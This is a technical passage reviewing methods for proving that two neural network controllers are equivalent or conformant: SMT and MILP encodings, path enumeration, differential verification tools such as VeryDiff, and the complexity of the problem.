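Eleftheriadis and colleagues don't build a merged network. They write both networks as one long logical formula and give it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula containing arithmetic has a solution. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) Each neuron gets two variables, z for its input and h for its output. One equation defines z as a weighted sum, and ReLU becomes a choice between two possibilities:

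(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

Both networks share the same input variables. The last part of the formula states that the networks are not equivalent, so that a solution is a counterexample and the absence of solutions is a proof. For the one-neuron controllers and a tolerance of 0.25, the full formula says:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z₁ = 2x − 1, and z₂ = 2.1x − 0.9
- (z₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ = z₁) or (z₁ < 0 and y₁ = 0)
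- (z₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ = z₂) or (z₂ < 0 and y₂ = 0)
- |y₁ − y₂| ≥ 0.25

It has no solution, because the outputs never differ by more than 0.2. If we replace 0.25 with 0.15, x = 1 is a solution.

Only the last line has to change to check a different kind of equivalence. For strict equivalence it becomes y₁ ≠ y₂, and for Top-1 equivalence it states that the networks rank different outputs highest. The implementation supports the 1-norm and the maximum norm but not the Euclidean norm. Most SMT solvers have difficulty with activation functions that involve exponentials, such as softmax and ordinary tanh, so Eleftheriadis and colleagues replace tanh with a piecewise linear function.

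Their experiment most relevant to changed controllers concerns a car's lane-keeping system. They trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller, which computes a steering angle from six inputs. They saved the network after 30, 35 and 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared each pair of versions. For each pair, the solver, Z3, showed in about two seconds that the two networks were not strictly equivalent. They then used it to check whether the steering angles always stay within 0.5 of each other, but it reached the ten-minute time limit without an answer on all three pairs.

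We learn little from the refutations, since strict equivalence rarely survives retraining, but the timeouts are more informative about the method. The networks' outputs range from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 is a quarter of the range. If the angles are in radians, as the training data suggest, it is almost 29 degrees. Z3 could neither prove this very loose bound nor find an input that violates it, so the experiment does not show how much five or ten more epochs of training changed the controller.

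Proofs were also rare in the other experiments. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained eight pairs of small classifiers to recognize whether a string of ten bits contains three consecutive ones. In each pair, one network had a single hidden layer and the other had two. Six of the 24 checks of approximate or Top-1 equivalence ended in a proof, all for the three smallest pairs. The largest of these three pairs had 65 hidden neurons in total, and the proofs took between 35 seconds and nearly nine minutes. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so if no other inputs matter, an engineer could run both networks on all of them.

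To test their program, Eleftheriadis and colleagues also compared networks with identical copies of themselves. Z3 proved every pair equivalent, including handwritten-digit recognition networks with 5.6 million parameters, which took about 25 minutes. These times are a poor guide to how well the method handles networks that differ. In another test, they took a digit network with only ten hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters and changed one parameter by at most 0.1. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that no score changed by 10 or more, but it failed to establish Top-1 equivalence within ten minutes. When they changed two parameters, every check timed out.

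A short calculation can be enough for cases like this. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so if the two changed weights lead into the hidden layer, they shift the inputs of the hidden neurons by at most 0.2 in total. Multiplying this by the largest outgoing weight bounds the change in every score. The SMT encoding contains no information about how similar the two networks are, which the differential methods in the next section use.

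### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz used this kind of program in a 2020 tool later called MILPEquiv. The tool encodes both networks and the equivalence property in a single program, and the networks can have different architectures.

The usual encoding of a ReLU neuron needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's input z, with l below zero and u above it. A variable d, which must be 0 or 1, says whether the neuron is on. The output h then has to satisfy

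h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d and h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z, and the first ensures that z is not negative. If d = 0, the first and third force h to be zero, and the second ensures that z is not positive. Tight bounds l and u help the solver rule out combinations early, but computing them also takes time.

With optimization, we don't need to guess a tolerance. For the one-neuron controllers, the solver can maximize y₁ − y₂ and then y₂ − y₁. The maxima are 0 and 0.2, so the smallest valid ε is 0.2. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) explain in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that MILPEquiv can also compute the largest radius around a given input within which two networks remain equivalent. They add that the tool worked well on several small problems, such as two digit classifiers with 84 ReLU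 neurons between them.

### Running the networks one after the other

Teuber and colleagues apply geometric path enumeration to two networks without joining them. In their view, a composite network would have much larger weight matrices, and padding it would cancel out any speed gained from comparing a large network with a smaller one. Their tool, NNEquiv, sends a star set through the first network. Whenever part of the set reaches the end, the tool takes only the inputs that belong to that part and sends them through the second network, which may split them further. On each resulting part, both outputs are linear functions of the same coefficients α, so the tool can subtract one from the other and find the largest difference with a linear program.

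On the one-neuron controllers, K₁ splits the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/2. The upper half then passes through K₂ without another split, because K₂ is on throughout. The lower half splits again at 3/7. This leaves three parts:

| Inputs | K₂(x) − K₁(x) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/7 to 1/2 | 2.1x − 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.1x + 0.1 | 0.2 |

The middle part exists only because the weight change moved the point where the neuron switches on, and it gets narrower as the change gets smaller. Teuber and colleagues found that such narrow sets can double the work and cause numerical errors. One linear programming solver gave drastically different answers to the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. NNEquiv therefore discards a part as empty only after a solver with exact arithmetic has checked it at least once. Teuber and colleagues recommend differential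 methods for networks that differ only by rounding.

The exact version of NNEquiv took about 15 hours on nine test problems. Teuber and colleagues reduced this to 26 minutes, mainly by enclosing the outputs of many neurons in a parallelogram instead of splitting at each one. If the enclosure is too coarse, the tool goes back and splits. Choosing where to split is difficult because a coarse enclosure makes many neurons look unstable when they are not. With one poor rule for choosing, the tool took more than five hours. With perfect foresight about where to split, it would have taken less than 11 minutes for the whole set.

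Four of the nine problems involve ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Teuber and colleagues took two of the original networks, retrained each one, and also distilled each one into a smaller student. They then checked each new network against its original with a tolerance of 0.05 and a time limit of three hours:

| Original | Change | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
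| 1_1 | retrained | 167 s | timeout |
| 1_1 | distilled | 85 s | timeout |
| 1_2 | retrained | 327 s | timeout |
| 1_2 | distilled | 109 s | 320 s |

The retrained networks' weights differed from the originals by about 0.48 on average, so exact proofs of a small tolerance are possible even after large weight changes and after distillation. But Teuber and colleagues trained the networks in a way that made them likely to be equivalent in some parts of the input space, and chose the size of each test region to be hard but manageable for the exact version of NNEquiv. The results do not show how often an ordinary retrained controller would pass, or whether these networks are equivalent over their full operating range.

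The other five problems use classifiers of digit images with 64 pixels, and MILPEquiv was faster on four of them. Teuber and colleagues suspect the number of inputs is the reason, since NNEquiv took much longer to solve linear programs with 64 inputs than those with five. Most of the controllers discussed so far have only a few inputs, which favours path enumeration.

A tighter tolerance generally takes longer to prove. Teuber and colleagues saw this when they varied ε between 0.005 and 500 on the ACAS Xu networks. But Habeeb and colleagues found that changing L and ε had little effect on how long nnenum took to prove conformance of the rocket controllers. Their result may depend on the values they tried, so a much smaller ε could still take longer.

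NNEquiv was also much better than MILPEquiv at finding counterexamples. On 900 problems with a limit of two minutes each, NNEquiv found 890 and MILPEquiv found 305. Leaving out MILPEquiv's slow calculation of bounds raised its total only to 315. Teuber and colleagues created these problems by sampling inputs at random, keeping the ones on which the networks disagreed, and drawing a small region around each. Running both networks at the centre of each region would therefore have solved all 900. The experiment is a fair comparison of the two tools, but it doesn't show that either is better than random testing.

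### Compressed image networks

Some controllers read camera images, usually with networks that have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Maximum output discrepancy computation for convolutional neural network compression*, extend the merged network to this case. They use ImageStars, which are star sets whose centre and directions are images. Both networks must perform the same kind of operation in each layer, so a shorter network needs extra layers, which can use one-pixel-wide filters to pass the data on unchanged. A final layer subtracts one network's outputs from the other's. This gives a range for the difference in each output, without having to choose a tolerance in advance.

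Mo and Xiang compared VGG16, an image classifier with 7.9 million parameters, with a quantized version a quarter of its size. Their quantization method retrains the network while simulating the rounding, so the weights may have changed by more than rounding alone would cause. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on test images, 80% and 81%. For a picture of an aeroplane with slight variations in its top left corner, the calculation took about 20 minutes and gave these ranges:

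| Class | Original score | Range for the quantized network |
|---|---|---|
| aeroplane | 16.0 | 43.1 to 46.6 |
| cat | −9.1 | −24.1 to −22.4 |
| dog | −15.0 | −44.8 to −41.4 |

Two networks with equal accuracy can thus have very different outputs. Mo and Xiang state that the difference is over 20 for all three classes, but their own figures give only about 13 to 15 for "cat". They conclude that this quantization method is not suitable for safety-critical applications. That conclusion goes too far for a classifier. The quantized network's scores for these classes are roughly two and a half to three times the original's, and "aeroplane" still has the highest score by a wide margin. A difference of this size would be a serious problem if the output were a steering command.

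The test region was also tiny, just one picture with small changes in one corner. When the two networks classified an image differently, the calculation could take one to ten hours or run out of memory. An engineer would particularly want to know how far apart the networks are in these cases, although running both on the image would immediately show that they disagree.

### Replaying a counterexample

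An ε-equivalence check returns a single input as its counterexample, while a conformance check returns a pair of inputs, one for each controller. For the rocket, each input is a position and a velocity, so a pair has four numbers.

An engineer should replay a counterexample on the real controllers, using the software that will run in the field and not the merged network. The engineer converts the inputs back to their normal units if the network uses scaled ones, confirms that they lie in the stated region, and runs each controller on its own input. The engineer then calculates δ and γ and checks whether γ ≥ Lδ + ε. In the one-neuron example with L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the inputs are a = 0.5 and b = 1, so the limit is 1.0. The controllers output 0 and 1.2, a difference of 1.2, so the violation is real.

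If the replayed values fall just short of the limit, the cause is probably rounding. Solvers may use exact fractions or 64-bit numbers, while the deployed controller may use 32-bit numbers or integers. A large discrepancy suggests a mistake in the merged network, such as a missing bias, the wrong input scaling or an unwanted ReLU on the outputs.

An "unsat" answer contains no input to replay, so a mistake in the merged network could go unnoticed unless the engineer tests the network first. One test is to run it on random pairs of inputs and compare its δ and γ with values calculated directly from the two controllers. Another is to compare a controller with an identical copy, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues did. The verifier should then answer "unsat" for every positive ε, as long as L is at least the controller's Lipschitz constant. A faulty setup that always answers "unsat" would also pass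 this test, so the engineer should add a known error to one controller, for instance by raising its output bias by 2ε, and check that the verifier finds it.

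## Bounding the difference layer by layer

Differential verification uses the fact that a changed controller usually resembles the original, which the exact checks in the previous section do not. It pairs each neuron of the original with its counterpart in the changed network and computes bounds on the difference between the two, layer by layer. It works best when both networks have the same architecture and nearly the same weights, as they do after rounding, light pruning or a small update.

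### Identical networks that appear to differ

Interval arithmetic computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron in turn. Suppose both inputs to the small network used earlier, with y = 3h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, range from 0 to 1. The first hidden neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The second receives −2x₁ + x₂ + 1, which lies between −1 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The output therefore lies between −1.5 and 3.5.

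An exact copy of this network also has an output between −1.5 and 3.5. From these two intervals alone, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 5, although the real difference is zero. The calculation doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same input, so it allows one output to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest.

Joining two networks into one may not make it easier to prove that they are equivalent. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) joined a network to a copy of itself and tried to prove, with two verifiers designed for single networks, that the outputs were equal up to a tiny tolerance. One verifier, ReluVal, timed out after several hours. The other, DeepPoly, is incomplete and could not prove it however long it ran. The paper's own differential tool, also called ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

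Part of the remedy is to store bounds as formulas in the inputs instead of as numbers. Paulsen and colleagues give the example of the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives a difference of up to 4.1, but subtracting the formulas gives 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1 in size. ReluVal already used such formulas, but it had to replace them with numbers at an unstable ReLU. ReLU(2.1x) then lies between 0 and 2.1 and ReLU(2x) between 0 and 2, so their difference appears to lie between −2 and 2.1 when it actually lies between 0 and 0.1.

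In a slightly larger example, Paulsen and colleagues round the weights of a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to whole numbers. Bounding the original and rounded networks separately gives a range of −25.76 to 22.93 for the difference between their outputs. Joining the networks first narrows the range only to −21.36 to 19.13, while tracking the difference layer by layer narrows it to −0.53 to 6.81.

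### The difference after one layer

Let v₁ and v₂ be the lists of values that enter a layer in the original and in the changed network, and let Δ = v₁ − v₂. The layer multiplies these values by the weights W₁ and W₂ and adds the biases b₁ and b₂. The new difference is

Δ' = (W₁v₁ + b₁) − (W₂v₂ + b₂).

If we add and subtract W₁v₂, this becomes

Δ' = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, scaled by the original network's weights. The other two are the difference this layer adds, and they are small if the weight change p is small. For identical networks with the same input, all three terms are zero at every layer, so ReluDiff passes the test easily.

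The activation function comes next. Let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs of two paired neurons, with d = z₁ − z₂, and let u₁ and u₂ be the highest values that z₁ and z₂ can take. Each neuron may be off, on or unstable over the region, which gives nine cases:

| Original | Changed | ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | −z₂ |
| on | off | z₁ |
| on | on | d |
| off | unstable | between −u₂ and 0 |
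| unstable | off | between 0 and u₁ |
| on | unstable | the smaller of z₁ and d |
| unstable | on | the larger of −z₂ and d |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

The last row holds because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. The main gain over separate bounds is that the difference between two neurons is no larger after the ReLU than before it, even when both are unstable and each has a wide range of possible outputs.

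We can try this on the small network and its noisy copy, in which every weight and bias is 0.1 higher. Both inputs again range from 0 to 1. Since Δ is zero at the start, the difference entering each hidden neuron is −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 0.1, which lies between −0.3 and −0.1. Both neurons are unstable in both networks, so after the ReLU the differences lie between −0.3 and 0. The copy's hidden outputs reach at most 1.2 and 2.2. The output layer then combines these contributions:

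| Contribution | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × difference in h₁ | −0.9 | 0 |
| −1 × difference in h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 × the copy's h₁ | −0.12 | 0 |
| −0.1 × the copy's h₂ | −0.22 | 0 |
| bias difference | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| total | −1.34 | 0.2 |

This proves ε-equivalence with a tolerance of 1.34, whereas separate intervals would give 5.82. Going through the linear pieces of both networks gives the exact range, about −0.97 to 0.09. The tracked bound is still somewhat too wide because the calculation adds up extremes that do not occur at the same input.

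### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff follows these rules but keeps the bounds as formulas where it can. If the final bound is within the tolerance, the proof is complete. If not, the tool runs both networks on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a real violation. If it finds none, it cuts the input region in two and starts again on each part. In the example with 2.1x and 2x, tracking the difference through the ReLU gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1. After a cut at x = 0, both neurons are off when x is negative and on when x is positive, and the range becomes exactly 0 to 0.1.

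With several inputs, the tool must also choose which one to cut. ReluVal picks the input with the most influence on the output. Paulsen and colleagues show that this can be the wrong choice when comparing two networks. In their example, x₁ has more than three times as much influence on the original's output as x₂, but the two networks differ mainly in how they use x₂. ReluDiff therefore estimates how strongly each input affects the difference between the outputs, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the highest result.

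Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, recognizing digits, and recognizing human activities from sensor data. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, while no other tool they tried proved more than 413. It was often ten to a hundred times as fast as the other tools.

The same researchers soon replaced ReluDiff with NeuroDiff. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), they found ReluDiff's bounds too conservative and developed finer approximations of the differences at each neuron. The new tool also adds symbolic variables to lose less information at unstable neurons. *NeuroDiff* (2020) reports that the tool was over 1,000 times as fast on many tasks as ReluDiff+, a version of the older tool. When the tolerance for the collision-avoidance networks was tightened to 0.01,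 NeuroDiff completed 53 more of the 142 tasks. The extra variables made it slower on some tasks, but only by seconds. The survey also mentions DiffRNN, which extends the idea to recurrent networks, whose outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

All these tools require each neuron in one network to correspond to a neuron in the other. Teuber and colleagues point out in their work on NNEquiv that this approach does not work for networks with different structures and performs worse as the weight differences grow. It therefore cannot handle a distilled student network.

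### From intervals to zonotopes

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber et al.) presents VeryDiff, a tool that replaces symbolic intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope is a star set c + Gα whose only constraint is that each coefficient in α lies between −1 and 1, so its bounds can be found without linear programming. The maximum of each component is its entry in c plus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G, and the minimum is that entry minus the same sum.

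A layer's weights and biases transform a zonotope exactly, but an unstable ReLU needs an approximation. If its input z lies between l and u, its output lies in a strip of slope λ = u/(u − l) centered on the line λz − λl/2. A new coefficient, scaled by −λl/2, covers the width of the strip. For z between −1 and 1, the output becomes 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25α, where α is the new coefficient.

Zonotopes keep more information than intervals. Two networks with the same input share the coefficients that describe it, and these can cancel when we subtract one output from the other. The new coefficients don't cancel, since each network has its own. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two copies of a network that has one stable and one unstable neuron. The difference should be zero, but subtracting the two zonotopes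 gives a difference of up to 1. The paper's strip around the unstable neuron is twice as wide as it needs to be, and the formula above would give a difference of up to 0.5.

VeryDiff therefore computes three zonotopes side by side, one for each network and one for the difference. The difference zonotope starts at zero, and VeryDiff updates it at each layer using the formula for Δ'. In six of the nine ReLU cases, VeryDiff can express the new difference with existing coefficients. The other three cases, where one neuron is unstable and the other is on or unstable, add a coefficient to the difference zonotope.

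If the final bounds exceed the tolerance, VeryDiff halves the input region along one input dimension. It chooses the input that it estimates contributes most to the width of the output bounds, both directly and through the unstable neurons it affects. Teuber and colleagues do not claim that the method is complete, because it only cuts the region parallel to its sides.

### Results for pruned networks

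Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with five other tools on one processor thread, with a two-minute limit per check. NNEquiv, MILPEquiv and NeuroDiff are designed to compare networks. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are general verifiers, which the researchers ran on joined networks. α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool at the 2024 competition for neural network verifiers.

The changed networks came from an earlier study and had lost some of their neurons to pruning, between 5% and 30% for collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) and 5% for digit recognition. The tolerances were 0.05 and 1.0. Speedups are medians over the checks that both tools completed:

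| Networks | Other tool | Its proofs | VeryDiff's proofs | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 110 | 150 | 141 |
| ACAS Xu | NNEquiv | 37 | 150 | 37 |
| ACAS Xu | MILPEquiv | 16 | 150 | 7,225 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 121 | 169 | 43 |
| digits | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 352 | 517 |
| digits | Marabou | 10 | 352 | 184 |
| digits | NNEquiv | 0 | 352 | 13 |
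| digits | NeuroDiff | 410 | 457 | 4.5 |

The median speedup is above 10 in eight of the nine comparisons, but some of these figures mean less than they appear to. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN was set to spend 80% of its time refining its bounds, so Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup of 517 may be exaggerated. NNEquiv proved nothing on the digit networks, so the speedup there comes entirely from counterexamples. The rows for NeuroDiff use an easier property, because its program checks only one chosen output of the network.

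On the digit networks, VeryDiff found 62 counterexamples, compared with 110 for α,β-CROWN, which begins by searching for violations with methods borrowed from adversarial attacks.

To measure how much the difference zonotope contributes, Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without it, subtracting one network's zonotope from the other's instead. On the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, it fell only from 150 to 149, and the simpler version was usually a little faster. VeryDiff's lead on those networks must therefore come mainly from its fast zonotope calculations and the way it splits the input region. With so few inputs, a moderate number of cuts may be enough to settle most neurons. Most controllers also have few inputs, so the difference zonotope is unlikely to help them as much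 as it helps image networks.

The experiments leave out rounded networks. Teuber and colleagues explain that no available equivalence tool comes with a principled argument that floating-point errors cannot invalidate its proofs. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards, but this does not account for floating-point errors that occur when the networks run. This is a serious gap for rounded weights, because the difference to be bounded may itself be tiny. QEBVerif offers a sound and complete analysis of quantized networks but does not apply directly to other kinds of network.

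### No gain for Top-1 equivalence

VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases of Top-1 equivalence with the difference zonotope than without it (885 versus 895 on the pruned digit networks), and it was typically slower. Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limitation of differential verification in general.

Suppose the original network ranks output i above output j by a lead of m, and differential bounds show that the change of weights reduces this lead by at most D. The new network's lead is then at least m − D. Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where m is zero or barely above it, and there the new lead is only guaranteed to be at least about −D. This doesn't prove that the ranking stays the same unless D is zero or negative, which is unlikely after a real change. Where the original has a large lead throughout a region, bounding the new network separately will usually show a large lead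 too, because the two networks are very similar, so the differential bound adds little.

The confidence-based version of Top-1 equivalence excludes inputs with small leads. At a confidence of at least 0.9, the original's lead is at least 2.2, so any D up to 2.2 is enough. Teuber and colleagues tested this property on networks that classify particle jets, which are sprays of particles produced by collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks have 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. They must be small to keep up with the experiment in real time.

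Of 1,600 checks, 1,427 ended in a counterexample, which is not surprising because heavy pruning had reduced the accuracy of several networks from about 75% to below 50%. VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining 173, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the checks that both tools proved, VeryDiff was about 325 times as fast in the median. This often-quoted figure therefore comes from at most 18 checks. Those checks tested confidence-based equivalence, so the figure does not indicate how quickly VeryDiff would bound the difference between two control signals.

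The benefit of tracking differences shrinks as the confidence threshold approaches 1, where few inputs remain to be checked. It must also disappear as the threshold approaches 0.5, where the property becomes close to ordinary Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the speedup is greatest at a threshold above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9.

### Networks trained further after pruning

None of the nine ε-equivalence comparisons in the table involves retraining. Pruning leaves most weights as they were, while further training can move every one of them. Teuber and colleagues therefore made a second set of digit networks by removing 21% or 51% of the weights and then training the networks until they had recovered their accuracy. They ran 3,200 checks with a tolerance of 1.0:

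| Version of VeryDiff | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| with the difference zonotope | 484 | 310 |
| without it | 106 | 154 |

Differential verification still helps after retraining, but about three quarters of the checks were still undecided after two minutes. Teuber and colleagues report results on these networks only for two versions of their own tool, so we don't know how the other verifiers would have done.

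The particle-jet networks had also been trained further, for up to one pass through the data. On these networks, both versions of VeryDiff proved the same 70 cases. The version with the difference zonotope proved seven more, and the version without it proved three others. One of the seven took 300 seconds with the difference zonotope. Without it, VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, although it had made four times as many cuts.

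A third set of networks distinguishes two varieties of rice from seven measurements. Here Teuber and colleagues compared pruning alone with pruning followed by five passes of training:

| Change | Proved by both versions | Only with the difference zonotope | Only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pruned | 199 | 37 | 1 |
| pruned and retrained | 339 | 8 | 0 |

Teuber and colleagues also plotted the speedup against the total absolute difference between the two networks' weights. For total differences below 20, the median speedup was over 100. It fell as the differences grew, and the method worked best when the total was below about 100. Going from two hidden layers to four also reduced the speedup, because each layer passes its approximation errors on to the next. They suggest making networks wider instead of deeper if engineers plan to check them this way.

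### Are joined networks good enough?

Researchers disagree about whether comparing networks requires a specialized method. Paulsen and colleagues concluded from their experiments that existing verifiers were poorly suited to the task, even when the networks were joined. In Habeeb and Prabhakar's 2024 comparison, however, some general verifiers did well, and nnenum later handled pairs of rocket controllers with a combined total of more than 2,000 hidden neurons.

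Teuber and colleagues reply that their results conclusively show that specialized tools are better for networks with similar weights. They did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's own program because, they say, it relies on joined networks and α,β-CROWN, which they had tested. Joining networks also has a practical risk. In 13 checks, Marabou returned a counterexample that was not a real violation, although all the other tools had proved the networks equivalent.

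The evidence is strong for lightly pruned image networks but weaker for small controllers. On the collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN proved 121 cases to VeryDiff's 150, despite being limited to a single processor thread and two minutes. VeryDiff proved only one fewer case without the difference zonotope. The comparison also did not include nnenum.

The two sides have mostly tested different kinds of pair. The five main rocket controllers are not copies of one another, so the third neuron in one has no particular relation to the third neuron in another. If we padded the networks to the same shape and applied the formula for Δ', W₁ − W₂ would be about as large as the weights themselves, and tracking the difference would gain little. Joined networks or path enumeration make more sense for such pairs. For a pruned or slightly retrained copy, a differential tool is the better first choice,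 particularly if the network has many inputs.

### Two inputs to one network

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues applied the same ideas to a related problem, comparing one network's outputs on two different inputs. They wanted to prove that a classifier makes the same decision for any two nearby inputs, provided it is confident about one of them, or in a weaker version, about both. Both inputs pass through the same weights, so W₁ − W₂ is zero, but Δ no longer starts at zero.

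It is surprisingly difficult to describe the starting set. Suppose the inputs x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and the input difference δ is at most 0.1. If both zonotopes use the same coefficient, they describe only pairs of identical inputs, and a proof would miss all the others. If they use unrelated coefficients, the difference can be as large as 1. If y equals x plus a separate error of up to 0.1, it can leave the region and reach 1.1. Athavale and colleagues solve this by giving the two inputs one large coefficient in common and a small one each:

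- x = 0.5 + 0.45α₁ + 0.05α₂
- y = 0.5 + 0.45α₁ + 0.05α₃

This describes exactly the pairs we want. Each input covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the difference, 0.05α₂ − 0.05α₃, never exceeds 0.1. When the method splits the region, halving the input range would lose pairs with one input on each side of the cut, so Athavale and colleagues halve the range of a coefficient instead, which leaves a small overlap between the two parts.

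The previous method for this property had been tested on networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. The new tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLU neurons in seconds for δ up to 0.001. A collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons took almost two hours at the same δ and a confidence of 0.7, but about three minutes at a confidence of 0.99.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study a property closer to what a controller needs. If any two inputs in a region are at most a given distance apart, a chosen output must not differ between them by more than a given amount. They mention a car's cruise control, whose commands should not change drastically between similar traffic situations.

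SABRE, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, builds on an earlier one, RaVeN. RaVeN tracks the difference d between two runs of the network and uses two straight lines to bound the difference between each pair of ReLU outputs. If d lies between −1 and 1, these bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 when d is zero, although they must then be equal. SABRE handles positive and negative values of d separately, which lets straight lines fit much more tightly. Fukuda and colleagues report that on 817 problems involving collision-avoidance and image networks, SABRE solved more cases in less time than methods that split individual neurons. SABRE is still incomplete, because the sign of d does not determine whether either neuron is on.

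### Different inputs and different weights

In (L, ε)-conformance, the two controllers have different weights and may also be in different states. None of the differential tools described here handles both differences. VeryDiff and its predecessors give the two networks the same input, while TwoSafe, RaVeN and SABRE run one network twice.

The same calculation works when the two networks receive different inputs, because the formula for Δ' holds for any initial Δ and the nine ReLU cases do not depend on where d comes from. If the first input component differs by up to 0.1 between the small network and its noisy copy, the differences entering the hidden neurons lie between −0.4 and 0 for the first and between −0.5 and 0.1 for the second. Continuing as before, we find that the outputs differ by at most 1.74, compared with 1.34 for equal inputs.

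One such calculation would not establish conformance, because the permitted output difference Lδ + ε is smaller when the inputs are closer together. A tool would have to repeat the calculation for several ranges of δ, or carry δ through the whole calculation as the merged network does.

Until such a tool exists, an engineer can combine two separate proofs. Suppose a tool like SABRE shows that the original's output never changes by more than η between inputs at most s apart. In a box-shaped region, we can go from one input to another at distance δ in fewer than δ/s + 1 steps of length s or less, so the original's output changes by at most (η/s)δ + η. If VeryDiff also proves that the two controllers are ε-equivalent on the region, then by the triangle inequality they are (η/s, ε + η)-conformant. For example, if s = 0.01 and η = 0.05, then L = η/s = 5 and the tolerance grows from ε to ε + 0.05.

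## How checking time grows with network size

The methods in the last two sections get slower as networks grow, and some of them ran out of time even on small networks. The region, the tolerance and the number of inputs can affect checking time as much as the number of neurons does.

### The worst case

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases in an exact check. At one millisecond per case, 20 unstable neurons could take 17 minutes, 30 could take 12 days and 40 could take 35 years.

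A better method might skip most of the cases, but probably not for every pair of networks. In their work on NNEquiv, Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which a short piece of evidence can always confirm a "no". For two networks that are not equivalent, this evidence can be a list of the neurons that are on at a violating input, since linear programming can quickly recover a violating input from the list. No known form of evidence that two networks are equivalent is always short and quick to check.

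"Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A method that was fast on every pair of networks would also give fast solutions to many problems in scheduling and routing. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof builds on earlier research showing that it is NP-complete to determine whether a ReLU network N can produce an output that meets given linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues compare N with a second network, which consists of N and some extra neurons that encode the constraints. The two networks violate ε-equivalence exactly when N can meet the constraints, so a fast equivalence checker would also solve the NP-complete problem quickly. Because the second network contains N, the worst case can occur even when two networks share most of their weights.

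In their later work on VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues proved that Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. The new network violates it only if it scores another option strictly higher than the original's choice. They therefore first had to show that the question about a single network is still NP-complete when all its constraints are strict inequalities.

(L, ε)-conformance is at least as hard to prove as ε-equivalence. Multiplying the norms of a controller's weight matrices quickly gives a valid Lipschitz constant, although usually a much larger one than necessary. With this constant as L, two controllers are (L, ε)-conformant exactly when they are ε-equivalent, by the triangle inequality used earlier. Any fast conformance checker could therefore also check equivalence quickly.

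### Why few inputs help

These results apply to the hardest networks, which may have any number of inputs and layers. Practical problems are often much easier. Teuber and colleagues agree with earlier work on path enumeration that the number of cases usually stays far below the worst case.

For controllers with few inputs, geometry explains part of this. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the second line adds at most two pieces, the third at most three, and so on. A first layer of 500 neurons therefore has at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 500) = 125,251 on/off patterns. If we ignored the geometry, the limit would be 2⁵⁰⁰, a number with 151 digits.

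The same calculation shows how much the number of possible pieces grows when two controllers receive separate inputs. In an ε-equivalence check, both controllers receive the same input, so their first layers divide a single plane with 1,000 lines into at most 500,501 pieces. In a conformance check, each controller has its own input, and any piece of one controller's plane can occur together with any piece of the other's. Each plane has at most 125,251 pieces, so there are at most 125,251 × 125,251, or about 15.7 billion, combinations.

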